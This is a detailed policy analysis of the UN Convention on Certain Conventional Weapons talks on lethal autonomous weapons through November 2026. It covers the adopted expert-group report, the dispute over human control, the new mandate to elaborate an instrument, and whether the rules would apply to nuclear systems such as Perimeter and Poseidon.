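Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer, and in far more detail, than they have discussed AI in nuclear command. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. On 4 September 2026, a CCW expert group agreed on a detailed list of rules that a future agreement could contain. Eleven weeks later, the parties failed to reach consensus that such an agreement should be legally binding.

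### From informal meetings to a drafting mandate

In 2013 the parties asked for an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), the term diplomats in Geneva still use. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The treaty's Fifth Review Conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party.

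For years the group's conclusions stayed general. It adopted guiding principles in 2019, and in 2023 it concluded that states must comply with international law throughout the life of such a weapon, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). Neither text was specific enough for a commander to determine how much of an attack to leave to a machine.

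In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept the task. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, but the group needed all three years.

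### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones. He worked from a "rolling text", a single draft that he rewrote after each round of comments. He introduced it during the group's second session of 2024, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version of 26 November 2024 and several revisions from 2025. Delegations treated no clause as agreed until they had agreed on the whole text, so a government could go a year without objecting to a clause and still reject it on the last day.

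UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July 2026 and a revision of 3 September, the day before the deadline. On the final evening, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that keeps a meeting officially within its time limit. The report's official adoption date is therefore 4 September, although delegates finished early on 5 September.

### Which weapons the text covers

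The rules apply to weapons that fit the group's description of LAWS. Diplomats call this description a "characterisation" because they have not accepted it as a final definition. The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes LAWS as combinations of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

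One example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an assigned area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer who uses this example in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), considers target selection the core of the definition. Target selection separates autonomous weapons from software that only informs a human's choice.

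The drafters dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Sari wanted it removed again, because people and machines share the work of identification. Before a Harpy takes off, people have decided which radars count as hostile and how close a match must be. A government could point to those decisions and claim that its weapon did not "identify" targets by itself. Sari preferred "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification.

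Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch said he understood the final wording of the characterisation to cover any system that "is capable of" the listed functions, whatever its designers intended and whatever its main purpose, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose or primary function. On this reading, a government cannot exempt a ship's gun by explaining that sailors normally fire it themselves and rarely switch on its automatic mode.

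He also explained an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". If officers have found a particular column of tanks and send a weapon against it, they have chosen the targets, even if the weapon selects which tank to hit first. If they send the weapon to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, the weapon selects the targets, and the rules apply. These explanations are on the record if governments later dispute the characterisation's meaning, although they are not part of it.

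The word "lethal" caused a separate dispute. In September 2025, China, India, Israel, Russia, the United States and others wanted to keep it, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella 2025). The December draft kept the word but limited its effect. A weapon could still fit the description even if an army could use it to destroy objects or injure people without killing anyone.

### The prohibitions

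Switzerland described the structure as a "two-tier approach", in which states ban some systems and regulate the rest. The December draft contained three bans on use. States could not use LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). They could not use LAWS if nobody could anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as that law requires. They also could not aim LAWS at civilians.

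The bans on indiscriminate weapons and on attacking civilians repeat rules that apply to every weapon. The ban on unpredictable effects is more specific to autonomy. A drone might correctly recognise military trucks in 95 out of 100 tests, but its commander might still be unable to predict what it would strike in a crowded town. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) singled out this ban as one to preserve. However, a government could use the words "as required by IHL" to argue that even this ban adds nothing to existing law.

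A fourth paragraph went beyond use, saying that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that could not be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch deleted it on 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine transcript, records his explanation that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to address the transfer and diversion of autonomous weapons but found nothing on the subject.

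The deletion left only a ban on use. A company could still manufacture a weapon that no army may lawfully use, and a government could export it, though other rules of international law might prevent the sale.

### Human judgement and control

The most disputed duty in the December draft was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. The phrase replaced the campaigners' "meaningful human control". "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary, so a military might supervise an armed drone over a city much more closely than a system that shoots down missiles at sea.

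Several measures specified what the duty required. Armed forces should operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly, for example by learning during the operation, unless a person intervenes. Armed forces should also confine LAWS to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

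None of this requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each strike, and it does not always require a human on the loop either. The December draft called for a way to deactivate LAWS in time "and/or" a mechanism by which they destroy or switch off themselves. A munition that shut down after an hour would satisfy that measure even if nobody could recall it. Officers exercise most of the control before launch, when they decide where the weapon may go, for how long and against what.

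The order of the words also mattered. On 1 September the campaign group Human Rights Watch asked the drafters, in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Afterwards the Turkish delegate and in den Bosch both spoke of "control and human judgment". If that wording was adopted, a government could argue that a technical safeguard, such as software that keeps a drone inside a boundary, counts as the control. Human Rights Watch, however, reads the report as affirming both human control and human judgment.

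### When a person has to judge the target

The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether a person can make all the necessary judgments before launch. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. In the ICRC's view, as Sari describes it, only humans can decide whether an attack is lawful. Since a LAWS by definition picks its target after a person has activated it, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike it might make will be lawful. That is realistic only if the weapon has a narrow task, so the ICRC wants strict limits on targets, time and place.

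Sari replies that the duty applies to the particular object under attack. An officer can decide in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but only the machine can check whether the vehicle its sensor detects forty minutes later is a launcher. If the law reserved every such check for a human, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept. Sari therefore wanted the human assessment in the draft to mean that a person must answer for the legal assessment but need not perform every part of it.

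His alternatives are also difficult for armies. A weapon could return the decision to an operator, but that would slow the attack and defeat much of the weapon's purpose. It could make the remaining legal judgements itself, but weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or engineers could program it to break off the attack whenever such a judgement was needed, but that would make it useless in many places where civilians or their property are at risk.

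Sari and the ICRC disagree less than they seem to. Sari shows that machines must do part of the checking, but not that they can do it reliably in a city, and the ICRC's limits would keep autonomous weapons mostly in places where a mistake is less likely. A Harpy searching for radars over open sea raises few problems under either account.

### Testing and accountability

Under the December draft, states should review the legality of a new LAWS and review it again after any change that significantly affects how it finds targets. They should test it in realistic simulations, train the people who use it, and reduce bias in its data and automation bias in its operators. These provisions resemble the measures that the United States promoted in its November 2023 declaration.

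In January 2026, observers noticed that the draft did not mention predictability, reliability or traceability (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). By June the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had added a requirement that a weapon's critical functions be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Sari considered this a sensible threshold because an officer should hand a task to a machine only if they can foresee how the machine will do it and account for the result afterwards. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in the law of armed conflict. On 3 September the chair tried to save the terms by explaining what each one required, but they were dropped before the text was adopted.

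The remaining requirement, in his summary, is that people can understand how a LAWS will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. He had already softened this on 3 September, because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". States now have to make understanding possible, but do not have to ensure that the officer using the weapon actually understands it.

The accountability provisions rest on the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The December draft obliged states to hold individuals accountable, suppress violations and have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, shortened one of the later paragraphs, probably the one on investigations, to its "essence" so that it would not interfere in internal matters. Governments were apparently more willing to accept that someone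 must be held accountable for an unlawful strike than to be told how to investigate it.

### Cuts in the last session

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what was dropped from the final report. The table compares that list and the chair's account with the drafts.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Making and transferring unlawful LAWS | States "shall refrain" | Deleted on 3 September |
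| Design and development | States must take the rules into account from the design stage | References deleted |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" | International humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Added between January and June 2026 | Deleted |

Narrowing the law to international humanitarian law matters mainly outside ordinary battles, because human rights law also protects people from the police and, to some extent, from occupying armies. The chair described the control duty slightly more broadly, as serving "international law applicable in armed conflict", which leaves some room to argue that it covers human rights law too.

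It is less clear what happened to the limits on targets. On 1 September the draft still included restrictions on the type of target, time, place, scale and number of engagements. Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions, and In den Bosch said the report specifies how people exercise control, so some version probably survived. The stricter limits the ICRC wanted had never been in the text.

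Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Neither source shows which government demanded which deletion. Turkey had an interest in at least one deletion, since it stated for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities.

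On 3 September Switzerland called the revised text a minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil said further dilution would be untenable. More cuts followed, but both states joined the consensus. They had little choice if they wanted negotiations, because without an agreed report the Review Conference in November would have had no agreed text to work from. The states that wanted a weaker text had less to lose from failure, so they could hold out longer.

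### Whether existing law is enough

The report is not binding, and France and Portugal reminded colleagues that they were not negotiating a treaty. Turkey called the text "a significant achievement" and then recorded its understanding that every "must" in it reflects duties a state already has, and that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

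Russia likewise told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It expects LAWS to have large advantages, including less harm to civilians. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form, and in 2024 it complained that "meaningful human control" has no definition in international law. Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions".

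According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, the United States also prefers to leave controls to individual states, in line with the law of armed conflict, and the Pentagon has set up its own working group on autonomous weapons. Britain "warmly" welcomed the September report and wanted a mandate that built on it, but did not join the states that called for treaty negotiations. Israel opposed a timetable for a binding agreement. China told the preparatory meeting that it supports the continuous development of rules inside the CCW and expected a "mutually acceptable" mandate, which committed it to very little. Apart from wanting to keep the word "lethal", India gave less indication of its position.

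The argument that existing law is enough is partly right. An army that bombs a market commits the same violation whether a pilot or a program chose the target. But the law developed around people who see a situation and decide. Sari and the ICRC both want autonomous weapons to comply with it, yet they disagree on when the decision takes place. If two careful readings of the same duty allow such different weapons, governments that write their own interpretations will probably differ too. Austria made this point when it warned of "a myriad of national approaches".

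### What the supporters of a treaty want

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that are designed or used to target people directly. It would limit the rest to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A house occupied by fighters would not qualify, even though a human commander might lawfully attack it, because a machine would have to work out from the circumstances how the house was being used.

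Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on systems that target people, along with references to human rights law, but it told the group that these could wait for negotiations. It urged states to adopt the imperfect draft because an agreed text would make it harder to argue that the subject was not ready for a treaty. Even after the September cuts, it considered the report a sufficient foundation. The coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) made a similar case before the last session.

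Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, which would have been enough to begin negotiations in most international bodies.

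On 22 October 2026, 50 states led by Ireland proposed that an expert group meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, to that year's annual meeting. The 50 included Brazil, France, Germany, Italy and Mexico. France was the only nuclear-armed state that Bot Mutiny names as a supporter. A year earlier, France had voted against the General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, so it was more willing to accept international rules on autonomous weapons than on its nuclear command systems.

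### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). These states wanted a binding treaty within one year. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The earlier count of 76 used a stricter test.

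Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. By Friday evening the talks had run past their deadline and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, The Straits Times reported in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, when the parties agreed on a compromise.

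The expert group will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. It will then recommend whether this should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Løvold reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". A mandate to "elaborate" can still produce a treaty. The UN has used the word in mandates for committees whose texts became treaties, including its 2024 convention on cybercrime, although those committees, unlike the expert group, knew they were writing a treaty.

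| Proposal | Task | Time | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland-led group of 50 | Negotiate a draft protocol | 25 days in 2027 | Binding |
| Russia's stated preference | Continue substantive discussions | Not specified | No new restrictions |
| United States | Develop voluntary norms | Not specified | Non-binding |
| Adopted mandate | Elaborate an instrument | 2027 and 2028 | To be decided afterwards |

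The new mandate is a small advance on the old one because the group now has to write an instrument. From 2024 to 2026 it could only collect elements that one might contain. The new mandate also goes further than Russia had asked for in September. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, called the result a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

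The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that the delay puts civilians at risk while armies deploy the technology. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflicts, though not yet widely. If their use becomes widespread before the end of 2028, governments will be discussing limits on weapons that their armed forces have already bought and rely on, and will find those limits much harder to accept.

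The consensus rule explains most of the outcome. About 100 of the 128 parties were prepared to support binding rules, but a few opponents could weaken the mandate until they were willing to accept it. The rule will apply again in 2028, when the parties must choose the legal form, so a government that dislikes the draft will be able to block it without persuading the others. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, notes that the CCW has not produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although a 2003 protocol deals with clearing explosives left behind after a war.

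Defenders of the rule can reply that it keeps Russia, the United States and Israel in the talks, and that a treaty would most need to cover the weapons of countries like these. The rule had some value in September, when Russia joined a consensus text that includes a duty of control and human judgement. Russia might never have done so if a majority had outvoted it.

### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the CCW

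No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly. In December 2025, the Assembly passed resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons with 164 votes. It reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It also welcomed the "ongoing and valuable work" of the Geneva experts, so the resolution's supporters were not trying to replace them. In October 2026, about three weeks before the Review Conference, 163 states voted in favour in another Assembly vote on autonomous weapons.

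Support for a treaty is smaller than these large majorities suggest. A government can vote for such a resolution because it wants more discussion or likes the reaffirmation of existing law, and still oppose binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' November count of 98 states is a better estimate of how many might take part in negotiations.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to start a new process outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the CCW have done this before, negotiating bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly also opened negotiations on the 2017 nuclear ban treaty by majority vote. Participants in a new process could adopt provisions the CCW has never accepted, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and rules on manufacture and transfer.

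They would have to do so without several of the main military powers. China, Russia and the United States never joined the mine or cluster munitions treaties. Russia has already said that discussing LAWS in another forum would be counterproductive, and Britain considers the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject. A treaty among willing states could still discourage the use of a weapon by stigmatising it, as the mine ban did for many years. But that effect has limits. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. Autonomous drones are also harder to recognise than mines, because they can look exactly like drones that a person is steering.

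## Whether rules on autonomous weapons reach nuclear systems

The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS does not contain the word "nuclear", but its drafters described autonomous weapons in general terms that some nuclear systems might fit. A system comes under the rules only if it falls within the scope of a treaty on conventional weapons and can identify, select and engage a target by itself. A nuclear system that fails either test must still comply with international humanitarian law, which most of these rules restate.

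### Scope: what counts as a conventional weapon

The CCW restricts certain conventional weapons but does not define "conventional". Diplomats normally use the word to mean weapons other than nuclear, chemical or biological ones. In the December draft, the description of LAWS began "Within the scope of the application of the CCW". The phrase was in square brackets because delegations had not agreed on it. South Africa's delegate read out a version containing the phrase on 31 August 2026, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations. A week after the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result as a characterisation "within the framework of the CCW", according to another United Nations transcript.

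Read literally, the bracketed phrase may not concern warheads. Article 1 of the CCW, headed "Scope of application", lists the kinds of armed conflict in which the treaty applies, but does not list weapons. The conflicts covered were originally wars between states and certain wars of national liberation, and a 2001 amendment added civil wars. The exclusion of nuclear weapons therefore rests on the treaty's title and purpose, and on the expert group's mandate, which confined it to "the context of the objectives and purpose of the convention". That is probably enough, because a government that claimed the rules covered a nuclear missile would have to explain why nuclear-armed states had accepted such a limit by consensus, in a forum on conventional weapons, when the text does not mention it.

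The December draft also left room to narrow the rules later, because it was "without prejudice to" future understandings, changes to the characterisation and "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". On the last evening of the talks, Turkey cited a clause of this kind but mentioned only future understandings. A nuclear-armed state could still propose an explicit exemption for nuclear delivery systems when the expert group meets in 2027 and 2028. CCW drafters have written exemptions before, as in the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, which leaves out smoke shells, flares and some munitions that combine fire with blast.

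Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead are hard to classify. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, crews can rapidly swap the conventional warhead on China's DF-26 for a nuclear one, and the missile can attack both ships and land targets. A lawyer could treat such a missile as conventional only while it carries a conventional warhead, or could treat it as conventional at all times because it can carry one. A nuclear-armed government might prefer to treat it as nuclear at all times, and therefore exempt from rules on autonomous weapons.

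Using the warhead on board to decide whether the rules apply works for the bans, which cover each use, but less well for duties that armed forces perform in advance, such as legal reviews, testing and training. The missile's sensors and software may be the same with a conventional or nuclear warhead, so a state that tested them properly for conventional use would also have tested much of what guides the nuclear version. The rules could therefore improve a nuclear weapon without formally applying to it. A blanket exemption for nuclear-capable weapons, by contrast, would let a government remove an autonomous anti-ship missile from the rules simply by certifying it for a nuclear warhead.

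### Function: identifying, selecting and engaging

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph that the group adopted. It describes a LAWS as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A system must have all three capabilities to count as a LAWS.

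The incendiary weapons protocol covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, so armies can avoid its rules by arguing that white phosphorus shells are for smokescreens. States cannot make that kind of argument for LAWS under In den Bosch's recorded understanding of 4 September, which counts what a weapon can do, regardless of its purpose. For example, a navy could not exempt a torpedo that can hunt ships by saying it was built to destroy harbours.

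South Africa had proposed a narrower test, under which a system would have to "positively identify" its target to be covered. Its delegation hoped the word "positively" would add certainty and make it easier to hold people accountable. But the wording might have exempted the least reliable weapons, since a drone that attacks anything vaguely resembling a tank does not positively identify tanks. The adopted paragraph does not include the word.

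American officials have paid more attention to how an army uses a weapon. In a statement to the Geneva talks, the United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise and attack tanks. The American military classifies the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it. The missile could count as autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find a tank. The adopted text combines the two approaches. It covers any missile with the capability, but exempts attacks on a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen.

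This exception matters a great deal for nuclear forces because planners choose the silos, bases and command posts in a nuclear war plan in advance, and a ballistic missile flies to the coordinates its crew has loaded. Nobody can recall the missile after launch, but it does not select its target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* similarly excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in locking on to a target that people have already defined. The ICRC does count mines as autonomous weapons, although they contain no AI.

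Guidance becomes target selection when the weapon can choose between targets. Sari's article for the Lieber Institute describes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns the features of a type of target before the strike and then compares them with its camera images. Users can set a policy for attacking secondary targets. If the bomb cannot find the intended vehicle and switches to a different one, it has selected a target.

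### Humanitarian law and nuclear weapons

In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave the General Assembly an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. The judges held unanimously that any use must comply with humanitarian law. They split seven to seven on whether using the weapons would "generally" violate that law, and the president's casting vote decided that it would. The court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence, with its survival at stake. Britain, Russia and the United States had accepted in their arguments to the court that the law of war governs nuclear weapons.

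The Geneva drafters borrowed from this opinion when they wrote in the December draft that humanitarian law governs all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". The judges had used the same phrase to reject the argument that the law did not apply to nuclear weapons because it predated them. The drafters added that the law applies "regardless of the technology used". In den Bosch removed the reference to technology on 3 September, explaining that some rules concern specific weapons and are irrelevant to others, according to a United Nations transcript. He did not mention nuclear weapons in his explanation, and the deletion does not weaken the court's opinion.

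States disagree about whether newer and more detailed rules apply to nuclear weapons. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, includes duties to verify targets and, in Article 36, to review the legality of new weapons. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rules the protocol had introduced applied only to conventional weapons, not to nuclear ones. France's 2001 declaration was somewhat broader because it referred to the protocol's provisions as a whole, not only to the new ones. The United States signed the protocol with an understanding similar to Britain's but never ratified it.

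None of these statements removes the older customary law that binds every state. British and French commanders would still have to distinguish between soldiers and civilians in a nuclear attack and avoid excessive civilian harm. But their governments can deny that a duty created by the protocol applies to a nuclear system, and lawyers disagree about which duties existed before 1977. One of the disputed duties is legal review, which is the most likely to make someone examine a weapon's software before deployment.

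A government could also take this position on the Geneva rules. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, agreed in September to conduct legal reviews only as its existing obligations require. It also denied that accepting the report made the report's rules customary law. Britain or France could make the same statement about nuclear systems.

Humanitarian law would also do little about a false warning. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one assessed. When a person chooses the target beforehand, all four can be finished before launch, and for a missile silo a planner can do this years before a war.

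Suppose a warning program then falsely reports an attack, and the President orders a strike on that silo. The silo is still a military objective. The program's error was about whether the country was under attack. That determines whether the country may use force in self-defence, which is a question the UN Charter governs. The false report could affect a proportionality judgement, since the military advantage of destroying a silo depends partly on what commanders think the enemy is doing. Otherwise, rules that restate humanitarian law would mostly not cover the error.

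### Five systems

The table applies these tests to five systems. The entries on function follow the September characterisation and the chair's recorded understanding of it.

| System | Public information | Scope | Function | Humanitarian law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI early-warning classifier | No state has published details of one in nuclear warning | Outside when it informs a nuclear decision | Fails: it engages nothing | Governs a resulting strike, but mostly not the false report |
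| Tool that ranks nuclear strike options | Officials discuss such tools in general terms | Outside | Fails: people choose an option and launch | Governs the choice of targets |
| Perimeter | Russia confirms it exists; the current design is secret | Outside: it launches nuclear missiles | Probably fails, even without a human crew | Governs the strike |
| Poseidon | Russia has announced tests; the guidance is secret | Outside with a nuclear warhead | Fails against a fixed target; might pass against ships | Governs the attack |
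| Dual-capable missile with autonomous guidance | Dual-capable missiles exist; independent target selection is unconfirmed | Probably inside with a conventional warhead | Passes only if the missile chooses among targets | Governs the attack with either warhead |

An early-warning classifier would use machine learning to decide whether a flash of heat comes from a missile, a fire or sunlight on a cloud. American missile-warning software is still rule-based, so as far as outsiders know, such a classifier is hypothetical. It would identify launches to report rather than targets to strike, and its warnings would pass through officers and a national leader before any weapon was used.

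A tool that ranks strike options comes closer to meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon. Software that ranks one airfield above another on a target list is helping to select targets in the ordinary sense of the word. But it does not engage them, because the President picks an option and crews launch the missiles. A tool that ranked conventional strike options would fall outside the definition for the same reason, so this gap is not specific to nuclear weapons.

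#### Perimeter

Perimeter is a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack has killed the leadership. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers and designers who spoke to Western researchers after the Cold War. In their account, leaders who fear an attack switch the system on. It then monitors sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If it detects explosions and the links have failed, launch authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

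The system entered service in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that it was still on duty. Russia has not published the system's current design, so outsiders cannot confirm that the crew is still there or find out what kind of software evaluates the sensor data.

If a crew still makes the final decision, Perimeter is not an autonomous weapon, because a human intervenes before any launch. A version without a crew would probably not be one either. It would determine when to fire, but planners would have chosen the targets in advance, and the Geneva characterisation requires the machine to select them. That characterisation would therefore exclude a machine that could start a nuclear war on its own, even though it covers a drone that chooses between two trucks.

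The drafters based the definition on the choice of target because they were worried about a weapon striking the wrong person or object. An automatic retaliation system raises a different worry, that it will fire when nobody has attacked. North Korea's promised "automatic" retaliation would raise the same worry if a computer ever carried it out.

#### Poseidon and the dual-capable missile

Poseidon is a large Russian torpedo powered by a nuclear reactor. A diagram of it appeared on Russian television in 2015, and President Putin announced the programme in March 2018. In October 2025 he said that Russia had tested the torpedo with its reactor running. Published estimates of its explosive power vary widely. Russia has not disclosed how the torpedo navigates or whether it can choose a target.

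In the simplest description, the weapon crosses an ocean to destroy a port. Radio signals barely penetrate deep water, so nobody could steer it, and it would need a great deal of autonomy to avoid obstacles and pursuers. But people would have chosen the port, and under the ICRC's approach, autonomous navigation does not make a weapon autonomous in the relevant sense. Turkey recorded a similar understanding of the September report, under which a system may navigate and protect itself within limits authorised by a human.

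In 2018, however, Putin said that such underwater vehicles could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads and could attack aircraft carrier groups as well as coastal targets. Ships move, so a torpedo that arrived days after launch might have to find and choose among them. If it can do that, it meets the function test even when Russia aims it at a port, subject to the exception for targets that people have specified. With a conventional warhead, it might then be a LAWS in the full sense, but nobody outside the Russian programme has enough information to say.

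Of the five, the dual-capable missile is the most likely to come under the rules. Suppose an officer sends a missile with a conventional warhead towards a fleet, and the missile's software decides which ship to hit. If the officer has identified that particular fleet, the exception for a specific group of targets applies. If the missile instead attacks any warship it meets in a stretch of sea, it is a LAWS. Fitting a nuclear warhead takes the same missile out of the CCW's scope, even though its software is unchanged.

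### The dispute over decision support

Delegations in Geneva have usually treated decision support as a separate subject from autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons does not cover it. Sari argues that the wording adopted in September may have made the boundary between the two less clear. Earlier drafts covered weapons and "functionally integrated" components, which he takes to mean parts that a weapon needs to operate. In his example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station is not part of the weapon.

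Some delegations wanted to delete, move or rephrase "functionally integrated", and the group replaced it with "operating together". In den Bosch said that the new words conveyed the same meaning and avoided a term that delegations understood in different ways. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a possible target, an analysis program may process the data and a weapon elsewhere may fire, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. EJIL: Talk! warns that states may have to treat sensors and analysis tools as parts of a weapon and review their legality under Article 36, because the text covers whatever is "capable of" contributing to this process.

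The wide reading could reach some software that also serves nuclear command. The same program might process radar data for an air-defence battery choosing which aircraft to shoot down and for a warning centre judging whether a nuclear attack has begun. If the battery worked without human intervention, the program might count as part of a LAWS. Lawyers would then review only its conventional role. The rules would still not cover its use in the nuclear warning centre, or a program that served only that centre.

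A weakness of Sari's argument, even for conventional weapons, is that it extends the rules to software that feeds information to an autonomous weapon but not to software that advises a person. The software and weapon together must still operate without human intervention, so a program that sends a list of targets to an officer for approval is not part of an autonomous weapon.

Many campaigners want rules on both autonomous weapons and programs that suggest targets. Their main example comes from Gaza, where Israel's armed forces used programs called the Gospel and Lavender to suggest targets, according to press reports in 2023 and 2024. The coalition Stop Killer Robots accepted that neither was an autonomous weapon but said they raised similar concerns, including automation bias and a loss of human control. If an officer approves a long list of names without time to examine them, the legal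 difference between advice and selection may matter little to the people on the list. During the final session, UNODA listed a side event on "Military AI Beyond Weapons", which the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO organised with a German political foundation.

Some governments have taken positions that partly support this approach. The African Group told the expert group that human judgement should come before control and inform it. A person can hardly exercise informed judgement if the information is unreliable, so this reasoning would also support rules on the tools that supply it. But the African Group was discussing LAWS and did not ask for wider coverage. Governments addressed decision support directly in the Seoul and A Coruña texts, though only in non-binding language.

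One argument for leaving decision support out of weapons rules is that the term could cover mapping software, weather forecasts, supply planning and translation, and few governments would submit all of these to such rules. Another is that existing law already deals with the problem, because a commander who relies on a tool must assess how reliable its information is. Britain told the Geneva talks that "It is not the system that exercises judgment, it is the human". On that view, a tool that advises a human may not need rules of its own. The United States has preferred to cover such software through the voluntary measures on testing and training in its 2023 declaration.

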